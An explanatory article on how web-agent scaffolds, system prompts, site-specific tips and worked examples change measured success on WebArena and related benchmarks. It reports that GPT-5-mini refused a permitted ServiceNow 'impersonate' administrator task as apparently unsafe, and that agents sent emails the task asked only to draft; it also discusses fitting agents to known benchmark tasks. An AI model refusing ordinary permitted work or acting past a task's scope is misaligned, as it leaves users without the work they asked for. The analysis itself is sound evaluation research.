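# How Prompts and Worked Examples Change the Measured Success of Web-Browsing AI Agents

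## What a web agent is told, what it does and how it is scored

A web-browsing agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate a web browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as finding the price of a product or posting a question on a forum, and the program clicks, types and moves between pages until it finishes or reaches its step limit. The model only takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. The software around it, which researchers call the scaffold or the harness, does the rest. In *cotomi Act*, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) describe the scaffold as the infrastructure that "manages browser state, composes prompts, and routes actions".

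Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for checking the results. Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced one of the most widely used, WebArena, in 2023. Their best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample. By May 2026 Oyamada and colleagues had reached 75.7% on the full benchmark, with three people checking the automatic verdicts. Better models and better scaffolds each explain part of that rise. Small changes in wording also matter. When Zhou and colleagues deleted one sentence about impossible tasks from their prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

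### One step of the loop

At each step, the scaffold converts a web page into a form the model can process, called the observation. WebArena can supply the page as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text list of the page's elements. Zhou and colleagues used the accessibility tree for their agents. A button appears in the tree as a single line with a number, a role and a label, such as `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'`. The observation also includes the page's address and the list of open tabs.

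An agent's score depends a good deal on what its observation includes. Oyamada and colleagues ran one model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, three times on 82 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. It completed 40.6% of them with the full accessibility tree alone, and 53.3% when the scaffold also listed in plain words what had changed on the page since the last step.

Next, the scaffold assembles the prompt. A copy of the WebArena code (*WebArena is a standalone, self-hostable web environment for building autonomous agents*) stores the prompt in three fields: an introduction with general instructions, a list of worked examples, and a template. The introduction and examples stay the same throughout an attempt. At each step, the scaffold fills the template with the current observation, the task and the agent's previous action.

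The WebArena baseline has no other memory, so a price the agent read three pages ago is no longer in the prompt. Other scaffolds keep more, which makes the prompt longer. Oyamada and colleagues found that keeping every earlier page in full pushed the input to about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) by the twentieth step. Replacing the old pages with short descriptions of what had changed cut the average input per step from 23,900 tokens to 6,300, with about the same success rate.

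The model then writes its reply, usually some reasoning followed by an action. A piece of code called the parser searches the reply for an action in the required form. In WebArena, the action must be between two sets of triple backticks. If the parser finds `click [1582]`, the scaffold looks up element 1582 and the browser clicks it. Because the elements are numbered, the model can pick one from a list instead of describing a button in words or guessing its position on the screen. If the parser finds no action in the required form, the browser does nothing and the step counts as an invalid action.

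After the browser acts, the scaffold takes a new observation and the loop repeats. The loop normally ends when the model issues the stop action, which includes its final answer. Zhou and colleagues also ended attempts early after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation. The sample code in the *WebArena* documentation for BrowserGym, a common programming interface for web benchmarks, distinguishes these two kinds of ending. Each action returns a new observation, a reward, and separate flags for an attempt that has ended and an attempt that the software has cut off.

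Scaffolds differ at every point of this loop. For example, the web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) receives a screenshot and information about the page's structure. Its model can give several actions in one reply, and the software carries them out in order.

### The WebArena prompt

Zhou and colleagues published their prompts in full. The one described here is for their "reasoning agent", which writes out its thinking before each action.

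The system message, meaning the standing instructions that come before any page or task, first describes the model as an autonomous agent whose job is to navigate a web browser and complete tasks by issuing certain actions. It then lists the model's inputs: the user's objective, the accessibility tree, the address of the current page, the open tabs and the previous action. Each input has a short explanation, for instance that the previous action may help in tracking progress.

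The action list comes next. Five commands operate on the page: `click`, `type`, `hover`, `press` (for key combinations) and `scroll`. Three more commands open, close and switch tabs, and another three go to an address or move back and forward in the browsing history. Each command has a fixed syntax. For example, `type` takes an element number, the text to enter and an optional 0 or 1 for whether to press Enter afterwards, with 1 as the default.

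The completion action, `stop [answer]`, has its own heading. The model should issue it when it judges the task complete, with the answer in the brackets if the task calls for one. The same heading includes the instruction to answer "N/A" if the model believes the task cannot be done. A short passage then points to a homepage with links to the other websites and a page of account names and passwords.

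The system message closes with five rules:

1. Issue only actions that are valid for the current observation.
2. Issue only one action at a time.
3. Follow the examples: reason step by step, then act.
4. Write the action in the correct format, after a set opening phrase and between triple backticks.
5. Issue the stop action once the objective seems achieved, and write nothing after it.

These rules serve different purposes. The fourth is there for the parser and has little to do with browsing skill. A model that picks the right button but omits the backticks makes no progress on that step. The fifth is about judging when a task is finished, and the third affects how the model reasons. A second version of the prompt, for a "direct agent", drops the third rule and asks for the action alone. GPT-3.5 completed 6.41% of the tasks with the direct version and 8.75% with the reasoning version, a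 difference of 19 tasks out of 812.

Two worked examples come after the rules. Each shows a sample page, a task and a correct reply. In the first, the page belongs to an online shop and lists a renewed HP inkjet fax machine, its price and three buttons, one of them for adding the machine to the cart. The task is to find the price. The sample reply starts with a cue to think step by step. It notes that the page lists the fax machine named in the task, gives the price, and concludes that the objective has been achieved and that the stop action should follow. It ends with the set phrase, "In summary, the next action I will perform is", and then the action between its backticks:

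`stop [$279.49]`

The parser passes on only that last part. The reasoning has no direct effect on the browser, and the evaluator receives just the price.

The second example shows the first step of a task that needs more than one step. The page is a map with a search box numbered 164, and the objective is to show restaurants near a place called ABC. The sample reply contains reasoning about how the map's search works, followed by the command `type [164] [restaurants near ABC] [1]`, which fills in the box and presses Enter. So the model receives one example in which the task ends and one in which it continues. Each consists of a single reply, and neither shows an agent recovering from a mistake.

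Zhou and colleagues say these instructions are largely the same as the guidelines they gave the human testers. This makes the comparison with people fairer, though the students could remember the pages they had already visited.

### The tasks and how WebArena checks them

WebArena runs on copies of websites that researchers host on their own machines. The main sites are a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the software development site GitLab, and the administration pages of an online store. WebArena also includes a map, an offline Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. Zhou and colleagues filled the main sites with data from their real counterparts and packaged them so that researchers can restore the original state after an agent has changed something. This setup avoids two problems with live websites, whose content changes between tests and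 whose anti-bot measures can block an agent.

The benchmark has 812 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues generated from 241 templates, about 3.4 tasks each. A template is a request with blanks, such as creating an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, where the site names are the blanks. Some tasks ask for information ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), others for a particular page, and others for a change to a site, such as publishing a post or editing a setting. Based on the published percentages, 36 tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the website does not provide, so the correct response is "N/A" or an equivalent.

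When a task calls for an answer in words, WebArena's evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, using one of three functions:

- `exact_match` accepts only an answer identical to the reference. It suits questions with one standard form of answer, such as a customer's name.
- `must_include` accepts any answer that contains the reference. For a task asking for a customer's name and email address, both have to appear, in whatever wording.
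- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model, originally GPT-4, whether the two answers mean the same. It allows "2 hour 58 minutes" for "2h58min".

By the count in *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, 176 tasks use `must_include` and only 45 use `exact_match`.

For the other tasks, the evaluator inspects the state of the website. A small program locates the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's programming interface or a script that reads the page, and the evaluator checks it for required values. If the task was to ask on the New York forum whether one needs a car in the city, the program finds the latest post, and the evaluator checks that its address belongs to that forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent's route does not affect the result, which is an advantage over older tests that compared an agent's clicks with a recorded sequence,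 because most web tasks have more than one valid solution.

An automatic check can still be wrong. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* that a score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether the evaluator recognised that it had. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a re-audited release of the benchmark, replaces `must_include` and the model judge with structured answers and fixed comparison rules.

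Four other benchmarks come up often in research on web agents. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, with people or a language model judging the outcome. WebVoyager uses only 15 live websites, and Xue and colleagues found that an agent that did little more than search Google could solve 51% of a sample of its tasks. WorkArena tests routine office work in business software. Oyamada and colleagues describe its simplest level as jobs like filtering records, filling in forms and ordering items from a catalogue. MiniWoB++ is an older set of simplified web tasks, which Zhou and colleagues class as interactive but not realistic.

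### Success rate and its standard error

The success rate is the percentage of tasks that the evaluator marks as completed. GPT-4's best result on WebArena was 117 of 812 tasks, or 14.41%.

This number is an estimate, since a different set of 812 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error then measures roughly how far the score on the sample tends to fall from the score on the whole pool. For n independent tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with a success rate of p, the formula is:

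standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.1441 and n = 812, the standard error is 0.0123, or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 12.0% to 16.8%.

Smaller sets of tasks give much less certainty. Oyamada and colleagues report an agent success rate of 80.4% on the 179 tasks they use for comparison with people, against 78.2% for the human testers. The standard error on 179 tasks is about 3 points, so a lead of 2.2 points could easily be chance. The standard error formula becomes unreliable with very few tasks, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such methods for fewer than a few hundred.

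Even on the full benchmark, 1.2 points is too low. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same template often call for the same steps on the same website. If an agent cannot find the sales report for one month, it will probably not find it for another month either, so the second failure adds little information.

Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error for tests with related questions. For each pair of questions in the same group, one multiplies the two questions' deviations from the average score. One then divides the sum of these products by n², where n is the number of questions, adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error, and takes the square root. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage,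 the correction tripled the standard error.

The effect on WebArena should be smaller, because its groups are small. If all the tasks in a template always passed or failed together, the benchmark would contain only 241 independent results, and the standard error on 14.41% would be about 2.3 points, or somewhat more because templates differ in size. The real situation is less extreme, since GPT-4 completed every task in only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. Copying one named GitLab project, for instance, is far easier than copying all of Facebook's projects, though both tasks come from the same template. If the correlation between tasks in a template were 0.5, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. To account for this correlation, *WebArena Verified*, the paper on the re-audited benchmark, averages within templates first and reports 95% confidence intervals.

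None of these calculations covers the choice of scaffold, which can matter far more. *CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 182 WebArena tasks, using websites rebuilt with different interface components. GPT-5 completed 26.4% of the tasks with the original WebArena scaffold and 69.2% with AgentOccam, another scaffold that also used the accessibility tree. The rebuilt sites make these figures hard to compare with ordinary WebArena scores, but the model and tasks were the same in both tests, and the 43-point gap is many times the standard error. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and treats performance as a property of the pair, because results like these can't be attributed to the model alone.

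## The system message: general rules, the list of actions and advice about particular sites

In the test by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-5 gained 43 points after a switch from WebArena's original scaffold to AgentOccam. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the newer scaffold by changing which commands the model can issue and how the scaffold presents each page. They used no worked examples, helper models or searches over alternative paths. They added the changes one at a time and measured the success rate after each, so their results help show what the action list contributes.

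### Revising the list of actions

WebArena's official list has twelve commands. In their first step, Yang and colleagues removed eight of them: a command for doing nothing, `hover`, `press`, the three commands for tabs, and the two for going forward and going to an address. They kept clicking, typing, scrolling and going back, and added two commands. `note` lets the agent write down a fact it will need later, such as the amount spent on a certain date. `go_home` returns it to the page of links to the other websites, but only in tasks that involve more than one site. They also list `stop` as new, but the original WebArena agent could already use it.

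They cut some commands because agents gained little from them. Few tasks need a second tab, and `goto` only helps an agent that remembers what content each address leads to, which these agents did badly. They cut hovering and key combinations because a model needs to know where the mouse is and what the keyboard will do on the current page to use them well, and it learns little about this from text.

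Across 812 tasks, the baseline agent never used the commands to do nothing, go forward, or switch or close a tab, and it pressed a key combination only seven times. It issued `goto` 511 times, about 12% of its browser commands, and `hover` 126 times. If the shorter list of commands helped by preventing wasted steps, most of the benefit must have come from removing `goto` and `hover`. The unused commands might still have distracted the model by being in the prompt, but the paper doesn't test that.

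On a development set of 190 WebArena tasks, the revised list raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 14.2% to 25.8% and that of Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash from 11.6% to 23.2%. Each model completed 22 more tasks, a gain of 11.6 points. The ordinary standard error for the difference between two such scores is about 4 points. It suits this set better than the full benchmark because Yang and colleagues took only one task from each group that shares a template. On all 812 tasks, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 16.5% to 25.9%.

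The revision clearly helped, but this doesn't show that a shorter list is better in itself, because other things changed too. The agent gained a `note` command, which it used 194 times. The command descriptions in the published AgentOccam prompt also include browsing advice. Under `click`, the advice is to move on to a similar element if a click has no effect, and under `type`, it is to break up the search terms or try related ones if a search fails. Yang and colleagues also let the agent choose a drop-down option with one click, and rewrote parts of the code that carries out clicks and typing. None of their tests separates the effects of these changes from the effect of removing commands.

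Attempts also became much longer, rising from an average of 6.2 steps to 13.3, with three times as many clicks. The baseline may have failed many tasks by ending too early, in which case the new prompt helped mainly by making the agent continue for longer. Not all of the extra steps were useful, since the agent issued only 512 stop commands in 812 tasks and must have run out of steps or got stuck in many of the others.

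### The later steps, and what the baseline was

The remaining steps changed the page text and the agent's memory as well as the commands. Each row of the table includes the changes from all the rows above it.

| Scaffold | GPT-4-Turbo, 190 tasks | Gemini-1.5-Flash, 190 tasks | GPT-4-Turbo, 812 tasks | Steps per task, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated WebArena baseline | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.5% | 6.2 |
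| Revised action list | 25.8% | 23.2% | 25.9% | 13.3 |
| No scrolling, whole page shown | 30.0% | 24.2% | 31.7% | 12.7 |
| Shorter page text | 34.7% | 30.0% | 37.1% | 12.0 |
| Selected parts of earlier pages | 36.8% | 32.1% | 38.2% | 8.6 |
| Planning commands (full AgentOccam) | 44.2% | 33.7% | 43.1% | 9.0 |

Yang and colleagues had noticed that agents scroll up and down when they don't know what to do, so they removed `scroll` and gave the model the entire page at once. The page text doubled in length, from about 1,650 tokens per step to 3,380. The success rate rose from 33.0% to 52.8% on the forum and from 24.4% to 35.0% on GitLab. This changed both the action list and the observation, and the two changes can't be separated because, without `scroll`, an agent that saw only part of a page could never reach the rest.

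They shortened the page text further by merging duplicate labels and converting tables and lists to Markdown, a more compact notation. A link called "My Account", for example, often appears twice in the accessibility tree, once as a link and once as plain text. The overall score rose by 5.4 points, but the GitLab score fell from 35.0% to 26.7%.

For the memory step, the model lists the elements on each page that seem important. The scaffold keeps those elements and their near neighbours in the page's tree, and drops the rest from the history. This added only 1.1 points on the full benchmark, which could easily be chance, but it cut the average attempt from 12.0 steps to 8.6, mostly because the agent repeated fewer actions.

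The last step added two commands for managing a written plan, `branch`, which creates a subgoal, and `prune`, which abandons the current subgoal and returns to an earlier one. The scaffold also hides steps that belonged to earlier subgoals. On the 190 development tasks, GPT-4-Turbo used the two commands only 15 times, yet it completed 14 more tasks than before. Gemini-1.5-Flash used them 102 times and completed three more. So the commands probably explain little of GPT-4-Turbo's gain. Having the plan in the prompt may have helped even when the agent never edited it, and some of the gain may be luck, since 14 tasks is only about one and a half standard errors on a set this small.

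Together, the changes raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate on the full benchmark from 16.5% to 43.1%, a gain of 26.6 points without any worked examples. How much of this gain came from the redesign depends on what the baseline contained. Yang and colleagues call the baseline a replication of the original WebArena agent and say they ran it in the same web environment, with the same corrected evaluators. They do not say whether it kept the two worked examples or the sentence about impossible tasks. If it kept the examples, the gain includes the effect of dropping them, which could be positive or negative. AgentOccam's description of `stop` still tells the agent to answer "N/A" if a task "appears insurmountable", but the wording differs from WebArena's. Deleting WebArena's sentence raised GPT-4's score by 2.7 points in the test by Zhou and colleagues, so the uncertainty about that sentence is small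 compared with the total gain but not compared with the effects of the individual steps.

### General rules and their wording

Besides listing commands, a system message usually tells the agent how to behave. Some of these rules counteract a model's training. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, or CUA, operates a browser from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI, it normally asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as entering login details, but nobody is there to reply during a benchmark run. The prompts in OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) therefore tell the model to keep going if it hasn't found the answer and not to ask the user anything, and they give it full authority until it completes the task. For OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the prompt adds that the user won't be watching. These rules make the test possible, but the score then measures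 a more independent agent than the one people use.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), the results of computer-use tests are sensitive to the system instructions as well as the environment. The rules of Online-Mind2Web forbid agents to use a search engine or jump to another site, so for that benchmark Google DeepMind switched off the `search` and `navigate` commands, deleted the sentences that mentioned them, and otherwise left its standard instructions unchanged. Human raters judged that the model completed 69.0% of the tasks.

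For AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a phone, Google DeepMind wrote a new system message with nine rules. Three of them are to scroll down before deciding that something is missing, to save changes unless told otherwise, and to use the Settings app instead of the quick settings. When Google DeepMind ran Anthropic's Claude on the same benchmark, it added a tenth rule listing eleven commands that do not work on a phone. Gemini did not need this rule because the software had already removed the unusable commands from its action list. Given AgentOccam's results, Gemini's shorter list might be an advantage, but Google DeepMind did not test this.

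It is harder to establish how much the exact wording of such rules matters. *Surfer 2* reports that minor changes to a prompt moved accuracy by 5–10%, but it gives no data, and its own results suggest treating that figure with some caution. The agent completed 69.6% of WebArena tasks with one attempt each and 84.9% when success in any of ten attempts counted. The same prompt therefore succeeds on many tasks in one run and fails on them in another. On a small sample, two runs of an identical prompt could also differ by 5 points.

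*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that rewrites prompts automatically. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and a language model then receives the scores, the transcripts and the full task descriptions and proposes edits to the prompt. An edited prompt is kept only if it scores higher on the same batch, and it becomes the new best prompt only if it also beats the old one on a separate validation set. Over several rounds, GPT-5-mini's success rate on WebArena rose from 18.0% to 27.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.5% to 23.5%, with no change to either model.

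This is a large effect for GPT-5-mini, but the experiment tested more than wording. Ma and colleagues gave the agent a deliberately vague version of each task, and it had to get the missing details from a simulated user by asking questions or sending a form. Much of the improvement may have come from choosing better between questions and forms. The edits could also change worked examples and notes about the environment, not just general rules. Ma and colleagues optimised prompts only where the starting version had done worse than a simpler one, and scores picked for being low tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. The gains over the simpler version, in which the agent could only ask questions, are 7.5 and 3.0 points.

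### SteP's hand-written strategies

General rules apply on any website, while site-specific advice describes how one site works, such as where a shop keeps its order history. SteP, an agent that Sodhi and colleagues published in 2024, relies heavily on site-specific advice. People wrote its 14 strategies for WebArena's tasks, each with its own prompt and built-in facts about the sites. SteP keeps the active strategies in a stack, with the most recent first, so that one strategy can hand part of a task to another and resume afterwards.

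Yang and colleagues reran SteP with GPT-4-Turbo and then combined its strategies with AgentOccam. The table gives the success rates on each site.

| Site (number of tasks) | WebArena baseline | SteP | AgentOccam | AgentOccam + SteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (187) | 16.6% | 33.2% | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Store administration (182) | 15.9% | 32.4% | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| GitLab (180) | 10.0% | 26.7% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
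| Map (109) | 22.9% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| Forum (106) | 21.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Several sites (48) | 16.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| All (812) | 16.5% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 41.1% |

SteP alone doubled the baseline's score and improved results in every group except tasks that span several sites. But adding SteP's strategies to AgentOccam reduced the total number of tasks completed by 16. The agent completed 11 more shopping tasks, but 17 fewer store administration tasks and 11 fewer forum tasks.

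In one forum task, an accurate instruction misled the agent. SteP tells the agent that the forums page lists only some of the subreddits (the individual forums), and that for the full list "you need to navigate to the Alphabetical option". In task 639, the agent had already reached a suitable subreddit, but it repeatedly left for the alphabetical list, explaining each time that this would give it a more complete list. The instruction doesn't specify when the full list is useful, and the agent followed it even though it no longer needed the list.

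On the shopping site, the strategies helped with tasks like drafting an email to the owner to ask for a coupon. The evaluator for these tasks looks for the unsent text in the contact form. Yang and colleagues found that capable agents send the email unless the prompt forbids it. Sending it empties the form, so the agent fails the task. SteP's prompt includes an instruction not to press the submit button. AgentOccam without SteP's advice kept sending the emails.

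These results are too weak to show that site-specific advice harms a good scaffold. The overall drop of 2.0 points is smaller than its standard error, and the losses on the forum and in store administration are each less than two standard errors. The combined agent also used different commands from AgentOccam. It used `hover` 198 times and `goto` 132 times, both of which AgentOccam had removed, and never used the planning commands `branch` and `prune`. AgentOccam without the planning step scored 38.2%, lower than the combined agent's 41.1%. The strategies may therefore have helped on balance, while the loss of planning and the return of the old commands may have lowered the score. Task 639 does show that a hint can do harm, but not how often this happens.

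AgentOccam tended to settle on a poor subreddit too early, and Yang and colleagues also tried to fix this without giving it any facts about the site. They asked it for several possible actions at each step and had a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo choose among them after weighing the value and risk of each. On the forum this agent reached 67.0%, against 61.3% for AgentOccam alone and 50.9% with SteP's strategies. Overall it scored 45.7%. The second model makes every step more expensive to run.

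### Per-site prompts at OpenAI and in Surfer 2

In January 2025, OpenAI reported that it had followed SteP and evaluated CUA on WebArena with a separate prompt for each website. It said the prompts, "inspired by the step paper", were meant to help where the model lacked knowledge of the benchmark's particular websites and to show it the form of answer each task required.

The published examples begin with the task, the website and the starting address, followed by tips and then rules for the answer. The nine different tips for store administration cover, for example, which menu produces sales reports and a control that looks like a drop-down menu but behaves differently when clicked. The GitLab tips give the model its user name and the place to invite new members to a project. The forum has only three tips. One is SteP's alphabetical list again, now with the condition that the model can look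 there "if you need find a relevant subreddit or forum". That condition might prevent the failure in task 639, though OpenAI published no test of it.

A new employee could find most of this advice in a manual, but other tips are about the benchmark and its tasks. The shop prompt says that an order counts as "out of delivery" if its status is "processing", which few people would guess from the words. Like SteP's prompt, it also forbids sending an email when the task asks for a draft. Another tip says that a task mentioning the branch `main` often means `master`. The map prompt tells the model to look up little-known places in Pittsburgh and specifies how to write addresses, phone numbers and distances.

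With these prompts, CUA completed 58.1% of WebArena. OpenAI listed the previous best as 57.1% for web-browsing agents and 36.2% for agents that, like CUA, use the general interface of screen, mouse and keyboard. CUA's 1-point lead over the first figure is smaller than the standard error, so the tips could account for all of it by helping with only a few tasks. OpenAI gives no score without the tips. On WebVoyager, CUA received the questions with no additional text and scored 87.0%, equal to the previous best, but the sites and tasks are too different to show how it would have done on WebArena without the tips.

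In *Surfer 2*, developers at the French company H Company added short starting prompts for each category of WebArena task, "loosely inspired by OpenAI's per-site prompting approach", to make the agent more consistent. They present the 69.6% result as evidence for their architecture, in which one model plans, another acts and a third checks the work. They reran the benchmark without their corrections to faulty tasks, which gave 67.4%, but they didn't test the agent without the starting prompts. Since they believe that minor changes of wording make a difference of 5–10%, their result can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

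### Hints that a model writes

People wrote the advice in all of these prompts. Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *JEF-Hinter*, let a language model write it from records of earlier attempts. The method has three stages:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system keeps the records of both successes and failures.
2. A language model reads a record and picks the one or two steps that decided the outcome, such as the point where the agent opened the wrong menu. A second call writes a hint from the full sequence of actions, with the page contents only around those steps. The hint has to fit on one line and may not contain user names or element numbers.
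3. When the agent starts a new task, the system searches the stored hints for those that match the goal and adds them to the prompt. It can also search again at every step, which costs more.

A hint for MiniWoB++ tells the agent to hold Ctrl while selecting several items in a list, because otherwise each click cancels the previous selection. In WorkArena, whose tasks run in ServiceNow's business software, agents often typed into the global search box when they needed the filter in the navigation menu. The hint for those tasks says which box to use and tells the agent to wait for the menu to load.

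Nekoei and colleagues compared these hints with two alternatives. One was official documentation, with a keyword search to find pages that matched the goal. The other was short notes written by people, which were available for only 16 difficult goals in WorkArena.

| Advice in the prompt | WorkArena, GPT-5-nano | WorkArena, GPT-5-mini | WebArena-Lite, GPT-5-nano | WebArena-Lite, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
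| None | 41% | 61% | 23% | 32% |
| Human notes | 43% | 66% | – | – |
| Documentation | 44% | 64% | 20% | 33% |
| Automatic hints | 48% | 68% | 27% | 34% |

The automatic hints added 7 points on WorkArena for both models, with a standard error of about 1 point on each score. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, they added 4 and 2 points, which are too small to distinguish from chance with a standard error of 3 points. Comparing the automatic hints with the human notes is not quite fair, because the human notes covered only goals where automatic hints had failed and so had less room to raise the average.

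Choosing the decisive steps was important. With GPT-5 as both agent and hint writer, the WorkArena score was 66.1% without hints, 71.5% with hints from one complete record, and 77.0% when the system used two records and picked out the decisive steps. On a task that involved sorting a hardware list, selecting steps raised success from 10% to 70%. The less focused hint was to use a roundabout method through the list's column settings. The better hint gave the sequence that works: open the filter panel, add the sort conditions and run the filter.

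Documentation helped less than one might expect, mainly because manuals seldom specify which button to click. The clearest exception was a task in which the agent had to "impersonate" another user. GPT-5-mini often refused, apparently because it treated the request as unsafe. When the prompt included the documentation page that describes impersonation as an ordinary ServiceNow feature for administrators, the agent went ahead. The page corrected a misunderstanding of the task rather than teaching the model how to operate the site.

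### Is site-specific advice a fair way to raise a score?

Yang and colleagues object that hard-coded strategies struggle with new websites and with tasks their writers did not foresee. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued more broadly that many agent benchmarks have inadequate sets of held-out tasks or none, which allows agents to score well through shortcuts that suit the known tasks. WebArena is one such benchmark. Anyone can read its 812 tasks and their evaluators, run an agent, look at the failures and write a tip for each.

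The people who build these systems reply that a company using an agent in its own software would tell it where things are, as it would tell a new employee. Nekoei and colleagues say that the narrowness of their hints is "not a limitation but a design choice", since human expertise and documentation are also specific to particular environments. They have in mind organisations that repeat tasks on the same platform. OpenAI's second reason, explaining the expected form of the answer, can be defended separately, because an agent that finds the right distance but writes it with an extra space has not failed at browsing.

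Both sides have a point, because they want the score to measure different things. A score achieved with good instructions is useful to someone choosing an agent for a known platform, but it is little help in predicting how the agent will cope with an unfamiliar site. Some tips are also easier to defend than others. Knowing where the sales reports are would help anyone who runs that store, while knowing that "out of delivery" means "processing" helps mainly with tasks that use this odd phrase.

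Testing the advice on tasks that its writers had not seen would answer part of the criticism, and Nekoei and colleagues partly did this. MiniWoB++ and WorkArena can generate many versions of each task, and they took the hints from versions that were not in the test. In a stricter test, they let the agent use only hints from other tasks. WorkArena scores still improved clearly, partly because tasks such as filtering a list and sorting it share steps. On WebArena-Lite, the differences were within the margin of error. They did not try the hints on another benchmark and did not expect them to transfer. Neither OpenAI nor the developers of Surfer 2 report a comparable check, so it is unknown how far their tips were fitted to individual tasks.

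A scaffold without site-specific advice can also be fitted to a benchmark, though less directly. Yang and colleagues chose their changes after observing how web agents commonly fail, and their 190 development tasks are among the 812 on which they report the final score. They also tested AgentOccam on 129 WebVoyager tasks with fixed answers. It completed 54.3%, and a rival agent called Agent-E completed 51.9%, a difference of three tasks. This shows that AgentOccam can perform about as well as a rival on live websites, but not that it keeps the large lead it had on WebArena.

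Advice about particular sites also complicates comparisons with people. OpenAI compares CUA's 58.1% success rate on WebArena with the 78.2% of the benchmark's human testers. Those testers worked from guidelines much like the original WebArena prompt, which has no tips about individual sites. CUA's system message included the locations of menus and the meanings of some of the stranger phrases in the tasks, so the gap between CUA and people with the same information would probably be wider than 20 points.

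## Worked examples in the prompt: what they teach and when they mislead

Site-specific advice describes how a website works, while a worked example leaves the model to infer which parts apply to its own task. WebArena's prompt has two worked examples, and other agents have used anything from a single sample reply to complete records of earlier attempts. How much an example helps, and whether the help is fair, depends on what it conveys.

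### What an example can convey

The simplest thing worked examples teach is the reply format. WebArena's rules describe the required phrase and the triple backticks, and its examples show them in use. Showing the format hardly counts as help with the test itself, since every agent has to know how to issue a command.

An example can also encourage the model to reason before it acts, as both of WebArena's sample replies do. This reveals nothing about the tasks, because a model can reason first on any website. But it does change what the score measures, because a model that reasons only when the prompt shows it how will do worse without the example.

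It is less clear whether an example of when to stop teaches the interface or the test. In the fax machine example, the agent issues the stop command as soon as it can see the price, and puts only the price in the brackets. This partly teaches the interface, since an agent has to stop to submit an answer. But it also gives information about the test, because it suggests that the expected answer is a bare price rather than a sentence.

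An example can also show how to solve a particular kind of task. This counts as help with the test if the test includes that kind of task. WebArena's second example explains how the map's search box works, and 109 of the 812 tasks use the map. That is a small hint, comparable to a line of site-specific advice. An example that showed every step of cancelling an order would be a much larger hint if the test included cancelling orders. In the extreme case, the example is itself a test task, and the model only has to copy the solution.

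Zhou and colleagues did not test their WebArena prompt without the examples, so it is hard to tell which of these effects matters most there. AgentOccam reached 43.1% with no examples, which shows that a good scaffold can work without them. But it differed from Zhou and colleagues' agent in too many other ways for the comparison to show what the examples contribute.

### From a sample reply to a library of routines

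WorkArena, the benchmark of office tasks that Drouin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one of the least task-specific kinds of example. Its agent's prompt includes one generic well-formed reply, not the solution to a task, so the example mainly conveys the format. WebArena's two examples are slightly more specific because they show pages and tasks like those in the benchmark, but they are the same for every task.

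Three other systems relied on examples much more heavily. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues published the first, RCI, in 2023. The name stands for "recursive criticism and improvement", and people supplied demonstrations for particular MiniWoB++ tasks. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, describe how it works:

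1. The model reads the task and the demonstrations and writes a complete plan.
2. A further prompt asks the model to find mistakes in the plan, and the model then rewrites it.
3. Before each action, the model adapts the planned step to the current page and corrects its format so that the parser can read it.

RCI completed 90.6% of MiniWoB++ attempts with GPT-3.5 and 94.0% with GPT-4. Agents like RCI needed only hundreds of demonstrations, compared with hundreds of thousands for earlier systems that learned from demonstrations through further training.

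RCI's score depended on the rounds of criticism as well as the demonstrations. Furuta and colleagues varied the number of rounds on six of the tasks and kept the rest of the method the same. When the task was to choose an option from a list, the agent succeeded in 56% of attempts with the recommended settings (one round of criticism and three of adjustment) and in 79% without the criticism. On a task with checkboxes, criticism raised success from 87% to 97%. The best settings therefore differed from task to task, and tuning them for each task would be another way of fitting the agent to the benchmark.

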